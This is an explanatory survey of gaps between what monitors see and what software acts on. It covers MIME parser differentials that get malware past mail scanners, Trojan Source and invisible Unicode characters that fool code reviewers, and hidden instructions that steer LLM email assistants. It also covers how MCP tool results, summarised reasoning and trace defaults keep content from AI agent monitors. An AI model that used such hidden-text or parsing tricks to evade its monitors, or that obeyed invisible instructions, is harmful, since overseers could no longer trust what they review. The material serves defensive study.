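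The team then sent messages through a complete mail system, using the harmless test strings that spam and virus filters are built to flag. Three of the 15 causes got a string past SpamAssassin, one of them only if the recipient used the Evolution mail client. None got past ClamAV, but the team couldn't test three of the 15 there because the standard antivirus test file can be altered so little.

A parser differential doesn't always create a coverage gap. Andarzian and colleagues suggest that the filters may also examine a message before their MIME parser handles it, or that another part of the mail system may alter the message on the way. They also observed that ClamAV tries to decode base64 whatever the headers declare. This helps a scanner, which only has to find the attachment, though it would be a fault in a mail program, which has to display the message as the sender intended.

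The two mail programs in the study, Evolution and Thunderbird, also differed on four of the 15 causes. A mail filter that copied Evolution's parser exactly would still differ from Thunderbird's on those four, and an organisation may have people using both programs.

Gmail identifies an attachment's file type statistically, using a machine-learning model. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) studied how attacks on that one component can weaken or defeat the whole malware detection system.

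### Rebuilding the message, or scanning every reading

Mail filter developers debated normalisation soon after network researchers did. In June 2002 Skoll, who developed the MIMEDefang mail filter, posted a patch for MIME-tools to the Bugtraq security list and offered to bet that plenty of ways past it remained. Skoll suggested that filters could rebuild every message from their own parse. The result would be valid MIME, so the mail program should interpret it as the filter had, though the extra processing might be too much for some sites. Wietse Venema, who wrote Postfix, also favoured normalising messages, and called it futile to try to anticipate every bug and ambiguity in other people's software.

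Kee Hinckley objected that normalising is hard and could turn something that had passed a scanner into something dangerous. Skoll (2002), in *Re: MIME::Tools Perl module and virus scanners*, asked how that could happen if the scanner and the mail program agreed on what was dangerous and on how to interpret the rebuilt message. The answer probably depends on whether the filter scans the message before or after rebuilding it. Rebuilding after the scan could turn a broken attachment into a working one, but the objection is much weaker if the filter scans the rebuilt version. Skoll (2004), in *Invalid "mimedefang.pl -structure" output and virus scanning behaviour*, still expected that some malformed messages would always look harmless to scanners and be hazardous in some mail program.

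Chen (2026), in *Defensive Handling of MIME Parsing Ambiguities in Email Delivery*, offers a way to avoid choosing a single reading. Chen, who was also an author of "Inbox Invasion", wants the scanner to cover everything that a recipient might see. Let *V*(*c*) be the set of attachments and other downloadable objects that mail program *c* would offer the user for a given message, and let *S* be the set of objects that the scanner examined. The requirement is

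*V*(*c*) ⊆ *S* for every supported mail program *c*.

Chen calls this coverage equivalence, although *S* can be larger than any *V*(*c*). The scanner parses the message once according to the standards and at least once more with code that approximates what tolerant mail programs do. It then scans every object from all of these parses. If this set of objects differs from what the strict parse alone produced, the message counts as ambiguous, and by default the filter should quarantine it or restrict access to it even when the scan finds nothing. Certain faults, such as directly conflicting structural headers, are serious enough that the filter should reject or quarantine the message anyway.

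Chen's method takes less computation than following every reading of ambiguous packets, because the scanner runs a few whole parsers instead of trying every combination of parsing choices. It still takes more computation than a single parse, and an attacker could exploit this to overload the scanner. Chen therefore requires hard limits on size, nesting and processing time, and the scanner must block any message that exceeds them.

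The weak point is the tolerant parser. It covers only the behaviour its developers knew about, and it goes out of date when the software it imitates changes, just as a network detector's profile of its targets does. Chen recommends keeping a collection of malformed messages and regularly comparing the scanner's results on them with those of the supported mail programs. The proposal was an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit, so it has no official standing. It expired in September 2026.

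### Parts that the scanner did not judge

Some mail products keep a record of what they didn't scan. Trend Micro's ScanMail, which protects Microsoft Exchange servers, has one log for messages with detected security risks and another called "Unscannable Message Parts". According to Trend Micro, the second log covers parts that the product didn't scan because of its scan restriction criteria. Version 14.0 also sends information about unscannable messages to a central management console, according to the release notes, so administrators don't have to check each server for it.

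Broadcom's mail products distinguish several reasons for not scanning, and they don't treat them all alike.

| Why the scanner reached no judgement | Product | What the product does |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't recognise the file's format | Mail Security | Quarantines the message by default |
| The file exceeds a scanning limit | Mail Security | Quarantines the message by default |
| The file is encrypted | Mail Security | Only logs it by default |
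| It can't take apart, extract or scan a part for some other reason | Messaging Gateway | Records "Unscannable for other reasons", sometimes with no filename |
| The queue for content analysis is full | Messaging Gateway | Bypasses the analysis and records "Threat Defense: Unscannable" |

Broadcom's *Configuring rules to address unscannable and encrypted files* gives the Mail Security defaults. For Messaging Gateway, Broadcom's *Unscannable for other reasons* stresses that this verdict is not an error. Broadcom's *Some messages get "Threat Defense: Unscannable" verdict* describes the full queue, a problem unrelated to format. The attachments may be ordinary, and the remedy is a larger queue.

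A clean verdict means that the scanner examined an item and found nothing wrong, while an unscannable record means that it reached no verdict. Suppose a scanner receives 10,000 attachments in a day, clears 9,900, flags 20 and records 80 as unscannable. Its coverage is 99.2%. Even if all its verdicts are correct, between 20 and 100 of the attachments could be bad. If the product counted the 80 as clean, the daily report would show 9,980 clean and 20 bad, and nobody would know that 80 still needed checking.

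Like Zeek's weird.log, these records cover only the problems the software noticed. Akhavani and colleagues attribute their bypasses partly to firewalls that misparsed requests and partly to firewalls that gave up on complicated input. A log of unscannable input could capture the second problem but never the first. Chen's draft would narrow this gap by having filters log each type of anomaly they notice, even in messages they deliver.

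### What strictness costs

The simplest way to close these gaps is to reject anything malformed, but legitimate software also produces malformed messages. Akhavani and colleagues don't blame firewall vendors for leniency, since customers may depend on software that breaks the rules. They still argue that strict parsing could stop their bypasses without much effect on usability, because HTTP-Normalizer accepted every valid multipart body they took from three software projects' test suites. But the test used only valid bodies, so it didn't measure how often the tool would reject the slightly faulty requests that real programs send.

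Mail vendors' settings suggest that strict handling of unscannable messages does disrupt legitimate mail. Broadcom's *Message receives an "Unscannable due to limits exceeded" verdict* recommends changing the default limits to make legitimate messages less likely to become unscannable. Mail Security is presumably lenient towards encrypted files for a similar reason, since businesses often send each other password-protected documents. Trend Micro's separate Email Security service stops scanning a message once it classes it as malformed, so the outcome depends on the action the administrator has configured for malformed messages.

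Neither Broadcom's advice, Chen's draft nor the WAFFLED paper gives the rate at which strict handling blocks legitimate traffic, which makes the dispute hard to settle. Suppose a company receives 500,000 legitimate messages a day, and one in 2,000 has a fault that the filter treats as ambiguous. Quarantining every ambiguous message would hold up 250 legitimate ones a day, or 1,750 a week. If attackers send five ambiguous messages a week, staff would have to review 350 legitimate messages for every attack. If only one legitimate message in 200,000 had such a fault, they would review 3.5 for every attack, and few administrators would object.

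Chen proposes introducing the checks in stages. At first the filter only logs anomalies, then it also reports them internally. Later it quarantines serious cases, and it rejects only the types of anomaly that have caused few false alarms. During the first stage, an organisation could measure the missing rate on its own mail before blocking anything, but any attack in ambiguous form would still be delivered in the meantime.

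## Invisible and reordered characters in text that people review

Staff who check quarantined mail, developers who approve changes to a program and analysts who read AI transcripts are all monitors. They usually read from a screen, so the software that displays the text is in effect their parser. If another program acts on the stored text, a reviewer can read every line carefully and still approve something different from what will run.

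### Stored text and displayed text

Computers store text as a sequence of numbers, and the Unicode standard assigns a number to each character. To display the text, a program looks up each number, applies any formatting characters, and draws the rest in the available fonts. Software that only processes text, such as a compiler (which turns source code into a runnable program), generally doesn't apply the formatting.

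Some invisible characters are part of correct spelling. *Unicode Source Code Handling* (Leroy and Davis, 2024), the Unicode Consortium's standard for program text, gives the example of the Persian word for "update", which contains an invisible character that keeps two letters from joining. Without that character, the word becomes the name Behrooz. Emoji also use invisible characters. AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* explains that the flags of England, Scotland and Wales are each stored as a black flag followed by an invisible region code.

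Other characters change the order in which text is displayed but not the order in which it is stored. Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left, so software needs rules for arranging a line that mixes them with English. Unicode's standard algorithm handles most cases, and writers can correct the rest with these invisible direction characters.

Whether a character is invisible also depends on the program displaying it. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and formatting characters in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet-style file. Of these, 130 had no visible effect in any of the three, but the paper notes that some might show up in other browsers or editors.

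### Trojan Source

In *Trojan Source*, first released in 2021, Boucher and Anderson showed that direction characters could make source code look like a different program. The attack targets code review, in which a developer reads each contribution before a project accepts it. They called code review the principal control against malicious contributions and argued that an attacker could bypass it completely.

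Compilers ignore comments and accept almost any character inside quoted text. A direction character in either place therefore causes no error, but it can move text on the screen so that a comment looks like working code or the reverse. The displayed version is also a valid program, so the reviewer sees nothing garbled. In one demonstration, the screen showed a check that the user was an administrator, but in the stored text that check was part of a comment and never ran.

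Boucher and Anderson built working examples in 12 programming languages. Only Solidity, a language for blockchain contracts, already had a defence in its compiler, and that defence covered only some of the direction characters.

Boucher and Anderson also tested ten code editors and three websites where developers store and review code. Before any fixes, six of the editors displayed the misleading version on at least one operating system, and all three websites displayed it in most browsers. The Eclipse editor garbled the text on Windows but displayed the misleading version on macOS and Ubuntu, so two reviewers using the same editor could have seen different things. Many editors colour comments differently from code, which sometimes produced odd colouring near the hidden characters, but Boucher and Anderson expected most developers not to notice. The tests did not measure how often reviewers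 were fooled.

Critics objected that much of this was already known, according to TechTarget. The paper cites earlier malware that used direction characters to disguise file extensions in email. But it added a method for making the reordered text a valid program, and evidence that the problem affected most of the industry.

Boucher and Anderson also looked for earlier attacks. GitHub searched more than a billion public code changes from January to mid-October 2021 for comments or quotations with direction characters that started reordering the text and were never closed. The search found 7,444 code changes, but 98.8% of the results were false positives, such as malformed text in right-to-left languages. The rest used related techniques, but none of the examples in the paper is a confirmed attack on a software project. The search pattern followed Java's syntax, so it may have missed cases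 in languages that mark comments differently.

Even with a 98.8% false positive rate, a project that had to check every match would seldom be interrupted, because the pattern matched fewer than one change in 130,000.

### Disclosure and fixes

Boucher and Anderson contacted 19 companies and organisations, starting on 25 July 2021, and gave them 99 days before publication. All 19 confirmed receipt, and nine committed to releasing a patch. Some recipients closed the report at once because it didn't resemble a familiar type of flaw. Five recipients paid rewards, averaging $2,246.

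| Product | Response |
|---|---|
| GitHub | Displays a warning banner and makes direction characters visible |
| Bitbucket | Makes direction characters visible |
| GitLab and Visual Studio Code | Make direction characters and possible lookalike letters visible |
| Emacs | Highlights uses that appear malicious |
| Rust compiler | Reports an error |
| GCC compiler | Warns by default |
| LLVM | Added the check to a separate code-checking tool, leaving it out of the compiler for speed |
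| Java | Declined to change the language and called it an issue for code editors |

Boucher and Anderson thought the long-term fix belonged in compilers. A compiler warning reaches everyone who builds the program, while a fix in one editor helps only that editor's users. Opponents replied that a compiler's job is to compile and that checks for suspicious code belong in separate tools.

Banning direction characters from source code would be the simplest rule, but it would penalise people who write comments in Hebrew or Arabic. Boucher and Anderson (2023), in *Some Vulnerabilities are Invisible*, recommend that languages forbid only direction characters that have no matching end marker in the same comment or quotation. Programmers could still use direction characters to correct the order of text inside a comment, but the effect couldn't spread to the surrounding code.

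### What the Unicode Consortium recommends

The organisation that issues vulnerability numbers had recorded the flaw against the Unicode specification. Work on a standard began with Twitter exchanges in November 2021, according to Leroy's conference talk *Unicode Source Code Handling* (2023). The Unicode Consortium published the result in September 2023.

Leroy and Davis advise against prohibiting direction characters, partly because a ban wouldn't solve the problem. In one of their examples, a loop appears to run through the Hebrew alphabet from first letter to last, but the stored range goes from last to first, so the loop never runs. The line contains no invisible characters, because ordinary Hebrew letters are enough to reverse the display.

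Their main remedy is to change how editors display code. An editor should divide each line into the units that the programming language recognises, such as names, symbols and quoted text, and always arrange those units in one direction. Text inside a unit can still run from right to left, but it can't change the order of anything outside that unit. Visual Studio and recent versions of Visual Studio Code do this, though they treat comments slightly differently.

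Code also appears in emails, error messages and other places that don't recognise its structure. For these, Leroy and Davis describe a tool that removes unnecessary direction characters and inserts those needed for correct display. The tool works only if the programming language allows such characters between units of code.

Editors and compilers can use different rules for where a line ends, much as web firewalls and servers can for where a request ends. In another example from the standard, the editor shows a comment with a safety check on the line below it. The compiler doesn't recognise the character between them as a line ending, so it treats both as one comment and the check never runs. Syntax colouring is unlikely to reveal the problem, because the editor colours the text using its own line-ending rules. The standard recommends that languages and editors recognise the same line endings,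 or that languages reject those they don't support.

Leroy and Davis are less keen than Boucher and Anderson on putting these rules into programming languages. They point out that misleading display matters only when a person looks at the code, so a compiler working on machine-generated code shouldn't need complicated rules about appearance. They do support warnings from compilers, editors and checking tools.

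### Text that an AI model also reads

A language model receives the stored characters, including invisible ones, unless an earlier step removes them, so a person and a model can read different text in the same email. AWS describes an email assistant that, when asked for a summary, also follows an instruction its user can't see. The user sees only harmless text and has no reason to suspect the email.

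In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) measured how often models obey such instructions. Each test combined a visible trivia question with a hidden instruction to give a different answer. Graves ran five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, all since superseded, and graded 8,308 outputs.

Without tools or any hint that hidden text was present, no model obeyed it more than 1.1% of the time. With a tool for running code, models obeyed it between 0% and 11% of the time, depending on the model and the test. When models also had an explanation of how to read the hidden text, the most susceptible combinations of model and test reached 98% to 100%. These high figures depend on that explanation, which an attacker who controls only a document or an email usually can't add to the model's instructions. Graves notes that this may be possible when the attacker also controls a tool's description. The figures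 count only obedience, so a model that answered the visible question may still have read the hidden text.

People who approve an AI agent's actions, like code reviewers, can be shown text that differs from what the computer processes. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) applies the Trojan Source argument to AI coding agents, which may ask for a person's approval before running a command with administrator rights. The person could approve a different command from the one on the screen.

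Mail filters can face the opposite problem, where the person sees the real message but the software doesn't. Microsoft (2026) reported a large phishing campaign that put invisible characters inside words such as "funding", so that filters searching for those words would miss them while recipients saw them as normal. Matches for Microsoft's detection pattern rose sharply on 9 February 2026 and stayed high on weekdays for about three months. That count excludes any messages the pattern missed.

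### Whose problem it is

AI companies have disagreed about whether they are responsible for fixing the problem of hidden text. In 2025 the security company FireTail compared six assistants. According to Cyber Security News, ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude appeared to remove the hidden characters, while Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek did not. FireTail reported the issue to Google that September, and Google replied that it would take no action.

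Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025) reports that Google classed the issue as social engineering (tricking a person) and so left users to deal with it. According to BGR, Google said the attack "can only result in social engineering" and that a fix would not make users less prone to it. This argument is weak when the deception depends on text that users can't see. They can be cautious about the assistant's summary, but reading the original email more carefully won't help them.

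In 2026, Microsoft introduced a mail filter feature for some business customers. It quarantines suspected attempts to give an AI model hidden or malicious instructions. According to Microsoft's notice to administrators, the feature quarantines high-confidence cases before AI tools can process them. AWS instead gives its customers sample code and settings, and each customer decides whether to use them.

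### Removing characters without damaging the text

AWS recommends removing one group of invisible characters before text reaches the model, or blocking any text that contains them. It warns that in some programming languages a single pass can leave some behind, because deleting some characters may join the pieces of another. Its sample code for those languages repeats the removal until the text stops changing. Removing the characters may turn a few flag emoji, including Scotland's, into plain black flags, which AWS considers acceptable for most businesses.

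A filter that removes every invisible character does much more harm. Graves warns that it can break emoji built from several parts and Indic scripts, which need some of these characters to join letters correctly. In Persian, it can turn the word for "update" into the name Behrooz. A monitor that reads only the cleaned text would then misread ordinary messages every day from Persian speakers, most of whom will never send the attack the filter is meant to stop.

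In the phishing campaign, cleaning the mail filter's copy was useful because the filter could then search the same words that the recipient would see. But if an AI agent acts on the original text, software that cleans only the monitor's copy removes evidence the monitor needs. Like a network normaliser, the software must also change what the agent receives.

*Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends checking both the original and the cleaned text, and raising an alert if cleaning removed control or formatting characters. The system should log what it removed and require approval when risky characters appear near code or database queries. People reviewing code written by an AI model should see a label in place of each invisible character. The code that prepares a transcript for an AI monitor should add the same labels, since it could otherwise delete these characters without leaving a trace.

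Making invisible characters visible can also mislead reviewers. Leroy and Davis recommend that editors offer an option to show them, but say the characters must keep their normal effect on the text. In their example, a sentence in Arabic and English reads "YouTube is a subsidiary of Google". If the editor shows the direction characters as markers but stops applying their effect, the sentence appears to read "Google is a subsidiary of YouTube".

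Restricting invisible characters by context does less damage than removing them all. A checking tool that follows the Unicode guidance would accept the invisible character in the Persian word but warn about the same character in the middle of an English word, where it has no effect. ActiveCampaign, the email-marketing service whose infrastructure relayed the phishing messages, also told ITPro that it treats heavy use of invisible characters as suspicious in itself.

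An invisible character alone is weak evidence of an attack. Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills* describes a scan of two public collections of skills, which are packages of instructions for AI agents. The scan found some invisible characters, but they were mostly part of ordinary emoji, and a few were in test cases for security scanners.

Lookalike letters need a different check, since each is visible and legitimate in its own script. Leroy and Davis advise against highlighting every letter that resembles a Latin one, because people who write in Cyrillic or Greek would get so many false alarms that they would turn the feature off. They recommend comparing whole names within a program and warning when two different names look the same. Flagging words that mix scripts helps less, because an attacker can sometimes write the whole word in the other script.

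*No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (2026) compared three ways of detecting substituted characters across 40 languages: a mixed-script detector, Unicode's list of restricted characters and the appearance of the letters in installed fonts. The ranking of the languages changed with the method, and substitutions that were easy to detect with one method could be hard to detect with another. A check that works well on English text may therefore work badly on Russian or Hindi, so developers would need to test a monitor separately in each language they expect it to receive.

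## Tool results and attachments in AI agent protocols

The result a tool sends back to an AI agent can include text, images, sound, files, links and data in named fields. The software between the tool and the model determines which of these the model receives. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for this exchange, lets agents use tools that other developers wrote. Its current revision dates from 28 July 2026.

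### From call to result

In MCP, a server is a program that offers tools, and a client is the part of an agent's scaffold that communicates with it. The client requests a list of the server's tools, which gives each tool's name, description and input schema, and sometimes an output schema. The model chooses a tool and writes the inputs, the client sends them to the server, and the server runs the tool and returns a result. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the client then processes the result and gives it to the model.

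When a tool call fails, the server may return either a result or a protocol error. If the tool runs but can't do what the model requested, perhaps because a date is in the wrong format, the server returns an ordinary result with its error status set to true. Clients should pass this result to the model so that it can try again. If the request itself is faulty, for example because it names a tool that doesn't exist, the server returns a protocol error, and clients don't have to pass it to the model. A log that stores only tool results would have no entry for the faulty request.

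One tool call can also take several messages. A server may need more information, such as the user's GitHub username, before it can finish. It then returns an interim result, and the client repeats the call with the answer and a new ID number. Since July, every result has had to be marked as complete or interim, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). A record of only the final result would omit what the server requested and what the user disclosed.

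The record may not identify the server. A tool's name isn't enough, because two servers can each offer a tool called "search". The July revision removed the opening exchange in which client and server set up a connection, and servers should now identify themselves in the metadata of each result. Logging code that discards metadata as bookkeeping would lose the server's identity. The July revision also mistakenly dropped an optional metadata field from five message types, mostly used when a server requests more input. The Model Context Protocol draft for the next revision restores it.

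### The parts of a result

MCP puts text, images, audio, links and embedded files in one list, called content. Structured data, the error status and metadata each have their own field.

| Part of the result | What it contains | Who it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Prose, or data written out as text | Usually the model |
| Image or audio | The file itself in base64, and its type | The user, the model or both, if labelled |
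| Resource link | A file's address and name, without its contents | The client, which can fetch the file |
| Embedded resource | A file's address and its contents | The user, the model or both, if labelled |
| Structured content | Data in JSON, matching the tool's output schema if it has one | The client, the model or an app |
| Error status | Whether the tool failed | The model, so that it can correct the call |
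| Metadata | The server's identity, tracing identifiers and details for extensions | The client or an app |

The labels are optional annotations on items in the content list. An annotation can name the intended audience as "user", "assistant" (the model) or both, and give a priority between 0 and 1. A monitor could use the annotations to identify which items the server's developer meant the model to read, but the November 2026 roadmap of the Model Context Protocol reports that most implementers haven't adopted them and may not know what they are for. The protocol's maintainers are considering dropping the annotations if they turn out not to be useful.

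The apps in the table come from MCP Apps, an extension that lets a tool display an interactive panel, such as a chart or a form, inside a chat. AAIF, the Agentic AI Foundation, gives a simple rule for such tools: content goes to the model, metadata goes only to the app, and structured data goes to the app and may or may not reach the model. OpenAI's *Reference* for app developers lists all three as available to the panel. The user can therefore see data in the panel that the model never received.

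### One weather lookup, three records

Suppose an agent looks up the weather in New York. The server returns a sentence, "It is 22.5°C and partly cloudy", and a structured record with the same temperature and conditions plus a humidity of 65%. It also returns a link to a chart of the day's hourly temperatures. The structured values come from an example in the MCP specification, which doesn't include the chart.

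An operator could log this result as a text-only record of the sentence, a full record of the whole message the server sent, or a full record plus a copy of the linked file.

| Information | Text-only record | Full record | Full record with linked files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.5°C and partly cloudy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 65% humidity | No | Yes | Yes |
| That a chart exists, and its address | No | Yes | Yes |
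| The hourly temperatures | No | No | Yes, as a picture |
| Whether the tool reported an error | No | Yes | Yes |
| Which server answered | No | If the server identified itself | If the server identified itself |

The text-only record looks like a complete answer to a question about the weather, so a reviewer would have no reason to suspect anything was missing. MCP recommends that servers also write structured data as text, and doing so here would have put the humidity in the record. But the text doesn't always match the structured data. In one of the specification's own examples, the structured data lists two users with their ID numbers, while the accompanying sentence gives only their names and email addresses.

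The full record has the chart's address but not the chart. A reviewer who opens the link a week later may find a newer chart or none at all, so the operator has to save the chart at the time of the lookup. The server's file list may not help, because MCP doesn't guarantee that it includes linked files. Saving the chart only improves coverage if the monitor can read images.

Even the most complete record of a tool's result doesn't show which parts the model received. Suppose the agent tells the user that the humidity is 80%. A monitor with the full record can see that the tool returned 65%, and might conclude that the agent misreported it. But if the client passed on only the sentence in the result, which didn't include the humidity, the agent made the figure up. These errors have different causes and fixes. To distinguish them, the monitor needs both the result the server sent and the version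 the client gave to the model.

### What clients pass to the model

Clients differ widely in what they pass on. *Structured Content vs Content*, a survey last updated on 4 June 2026, checked the source code of 19 open-source clients to see how they handled results with both content and structured data.

| What the client passed to the model | Clients |
|---|---|
| Content only | 10 |
| Structured data in place of the text | 4 |
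| Both | 4 |
| Both, or structured data alone if the content list was empty | 1 |

The 19 clients come from 18 projects, because the Python and .NET versions of one project behaved differently and are counted separately. One of the ten content-only clients passed on only the text of the first item in the list. Three others replaced an empty list with the words "(No response)", which would be false if the server had put its answer in the structured field.

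AAIF tells app developers that structured data is hidden from the model whenever content is present, and a preview of the MCP Apps documentation from Model Context Protocol has the same rule. But nine of the 19 clients surveyed passed structured data to the model even when there was also text. The survey couldn't cover closed-source products, and clients change quickly, so its numbers are better evidence that behaviour varies than of what any particular client does now.

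Servers can also discard information before it reaches the client, and no record made by the client can recover it. *MCP tool results · server-side field-emission survey* covers 22 popular open-source servers. Eighteen sent only content, and in ten of those the developers had turned structured data into prose or another rendered format. One search server, for instance, left out of its text the relevance scores it received from the service behind it. Three servers sent both content and structured data. The last one had an output schema for every database tool, but its own code removed both the schema and the structured data.

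The two surveys' findings help explain each other. Server developers had little reason to send structured data because most of the surveyed clients ignored it, and client developers had little reason to read it because few servers sent it.

One charting server in the survey put the chart's address in the text and the chart's specification in the metadata, which is a misuse of that field according to the survey. The equivalent for the weather lookup would be returning hourly temperatures as readable data only in the part of the result that a logging tool is most likely to skip.

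A person watching the agent's screen can also be misled. Jim_Beno (2026), in *MCP tool results containing only structuredContent are silently dropped*, reported that when a result had structured data but no content, the coding tool Cursor displayed the data on screen but gave the model an empty result, with no error. Cursor's staff confirmed that this was unintended and said they were tracking it. According to the report, Cursor's hook for running a user's own code after each tool call supplies only the content and the error status. A logger built on this hook would never receive structured data from any server.

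Some developers want to show users data that the model doesn't receive. In *MCP Apps*, a thread on Cursor's user forum, one developer explains that the data behind a chart can be large and that the server checks it for each user. The server therefore sends the data as metadata, which should reach the panel that displays the chart without entering the model's context. Another developer had found that data meant for the panel confused some models. The thread began as a bug report because Cursor was dropping the metadata before it reached the panel, a fault that Cursor's staff reproduced. When the design works as intended, a log of the model's input contains none of the chart's data, so an operator who wants to monitor that data has to record the server's messages directly.

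### Duplicated data and schema checks

MCP's maintainers acknowledge in their roadmap that returning content and structured data together "has confused server and client authors alike and produced diverging implementations". They plan to redesign the result's shape, and a working group is forming to do it. The next revision is due on 30 March 2027, but the roadmap doesn't commit them to including the change. Jim_Beno adds that in May 2026 the maintainers deferred an earlier proposal to clarify what the model should see.

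The duplication exists for older clients. *Tools inputSchema & outputSchema Conform to JSON Schema 2020-12* (McBride and Hungerford, 2026), an accepted proposal that is now part of the standard, allows structured data to be any JSON value. Structured data previously had to be an object with named fields, so a tool that returned a plain list, such as a series of hourly forecasts, had to wrap the list in an object. Older clients may reject a plain list, so the proposal requires servers that send one to include the same data as text.

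Datalayer's *Results* gives a practical reason for returning structured data. One of the company's tools used to return a table as tab-separated text, and agents found a value by counting tabs. When the columns moved, an agent read the wrong column and continued without an error. The tools now return both text and structured data. Datalayer always includes the text because most clients still can't read a result that has only structured data.

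However, the two copies can disagree, and a monitor may read one while the model reads the other. This is similar to the Android flaw, where an archive could contain two files with the same name. The server survey found that, among the official software kits for building servers, the Go kit writes an exact copy of the structured data as text, the Python kit writes it with different spacing, and the TypeScript kit writes no copy unless the developer adds one. Different spacing is harmless to a reader, but it would cause a simple comparison of the two copies to raise false alarms.

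Schema validation checks that the structured data has the form the tool declared, but it doesn't compare the copies either. A server with an output schema must send data that fits it, and the specification says that clients *should* check. McBride and Hungerford are stricter, saying that implementations must continue to validate all inputs and outputs. They also recommend rejecting a schema that fails to validate because it refers to an outside document the software can't load, rather than treating it as if it allowed anything.

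A valid record can still be wrong or contain fields the schema doesn't mention. The specification's weather schema requires temperature, conditions and humidity, but the temperature can be any number, so 900 degrees would pass. The schema doesn't forbid other fields, so a record with an added wind speed would pass too. If the logging code keeps only the three declared fields, the wind speed is lost, as the refund amount was in the airline example.

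The change to structured data could cause similar losses in code written before July. McBride and Hungerford warn that some programs that read fields from a result will no longer compile until their developers add a check that the result is an object. The compile error is helpful because it forces someone to look at the code. Logging code in a more permissive language might instead find no fields in a plain list and store nothing.

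A monitor and a tool can also parse the same tool call differently. *Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, 2026) found that 43 of 55 pairs of deployed parsers read at least one test tool call differently, though none disagreed on harmless control inputs. These disagreements are a reason to have the monitor check the same parsed object that the tool runs on.

### Files that stay outside the transcript

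Large files are awkward for agents because a model's context has limited space. FutureSearch, a company whose tools process datasets, receives users' files directly on its server. Its *How to Upload Large Files to an MCP Server* explains that a 36-character identifier then represents the whole dataset in the model's context. A transcript of the conversation therefore contains the identifier but none of the dataset's rows.

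MCP may soon have a standard way to upload files without passing them through the model's context. Model Context Protocol's *Exploring File Uploads and Downloads in MCP* (2026) describes a draft extension in which the client first sends the server a file's name, type and size. If the server accepts, it returns an upload address, and the client sends the file there directly. The model makes one tool call and gets one result, and neither the file nor the address enters its context. The maintainers reason that the agent has to know some things about a file, but the model doesn't have to read every byte.

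Downloads work in a similar way. In the maintainers' example, a tool exports a file of about 210 MB and the model receives "Exported q3-orders.csv." The download address is in the metadata and expires at a set time. A monitor that reads the transcript the next day would therefore have the file's name but no way to open the file, even if the log had kept the metadata.

The draft allows for a digest, a short code computed from a file's contents, which the client can use to check that the file arrived undamaged. If a log also stored the digest, an auditor could later confirm that a saved copy is the file the agent handled. The digest is optional, though, and the maintainers point out that it doesn't show whether a file is safe. The user also approves an upload before the client knows where the file will go, so a record of the approval doesn't show that the user agreed to the destination. The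 draft recommends that the agent's software restrict uploads to a list of permitted destinations, but the maintainers haven't decided whether to make this compulsory.

Model providers also use file references in their own interfaces. According to Anthropic's documentation in 2025, customers could upload a file once and then refer to it by an identifier instead of sending its content with every request. They couldn't download the files they had uploaded, so a team that had logged only the identifier and kept no copy of the file couldn't have recovered it from Anthropic.

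### Reasoning, search results and code

Some content reaches a customer's log in a form that the customer can store but not read. In 2025, both Anthropic and OpenAI gave customers summaries of their newer models' reasoning instead of the full text. Anthropic said in its documentation that this prevented misuse and that a different model wrote the summaries. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in 2024, it cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning itself as reasons for withholding the full reasoning. An outside monitor that reads such a summary sees only another model's account of the reasoning, so anything the summary omits is a coverage gap for that monitor, though not for the provider.

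Anthropic and OpenAI could also send the reasoning itself in encrypted form. When a customer sent the encrypted reasoning back with a later request, Anthropic used it to verify that its model had produced the reasoning. OpenAI offered encrypted reasoning mainly to customers who didn't want the company to store their conversations. These customers kept the reasoning and returned it on the next turn so the model could continue from its earlier work.

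Anthropic's web search tool also encrypted part of its results. Customers could read each page's address and title, but the page's content came in an encrypted field, which they had to send back to Anthropic on later turns so that the model could cite the page. A monitor could visit the address, but, as with the weather chart, the page might have changed since the model read it.

Code written by the agent can keep tool results out of the model's context. In late 2025, Anthropic introduced a feature that let Claude write a program to call several tools, with only the program's final output going to the model. The stated aims were less delay and fewer tokens (the units of text that models process and customers pay for). In the June survey of MCP clients, two clients also gave the agent's code a different set of fields than they gave the model in conversation.

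If the agent's program looks up the weather in 50 cities and prints the name of the warmest, the model receives only that name. A monitor that reads only the model's context can't tell whether the program compared all 50 temperatures or failed to get half of them. With Anthropic's feature, the customer's software still ran their tools and supplied each result to the program, so that software could have logged all 50 results.

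## Trace standards and transcript scanners for AI agents

Developers of AI agents often rely on instrumentation, ready-made code that records each step as the agent runs. The record of one step, such as a model call or a tool call, is called a span, and a run's spans make up a trace. A monitor that works from traces can evaluate only what the instrumentation recorded, and only if the monitor's code looks it up by the right name.

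OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, maintains shared names and formats for trace data, so that one company's viewer can read traces from another company's software. Its conventions for generative AI define labelled values, called attributes, that instrumentation attaches to each span.

### Message content is off by default

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* gives each attribute a requirement level. Every span for a model call must have the type of operation and the model's provider, and it should have token counts and the reason the model stopped writing. The messages sent to the model, its replies, the system instructions and the definitions of the available tools are opt-in, so they are missing unless a developer switches them on. A trace with default settings can therefore show that an agent called a model 40 times, and how many tokens each call used,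 but include none of the text the model read or wrote.

The main reason is privacy. OpenTelemetry warns that messages are likely to contain sensitive information, including personal data. A company may let many more engineers see its performance traces than its customers' conversations. Google leaves prompts out of the logs of its Agent Development Kit (ADK), a toolkit for building agents, for security reasons. NVIDIA's guardrails software also records only metadata unless a developer opts in, according to the company's *Capturing Prompt and Response Content*.

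Size matters too. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026) contrasts AI calls with ordinary web requests, which produce far less data. Agents make this worse because they usually send the whole conversation back to the model at every call, so a trace that records each call's full input stores the early messages again and again. If each of *n* calls adds *m* tokens to the conversation, the recorded inputs come to

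*m* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens.

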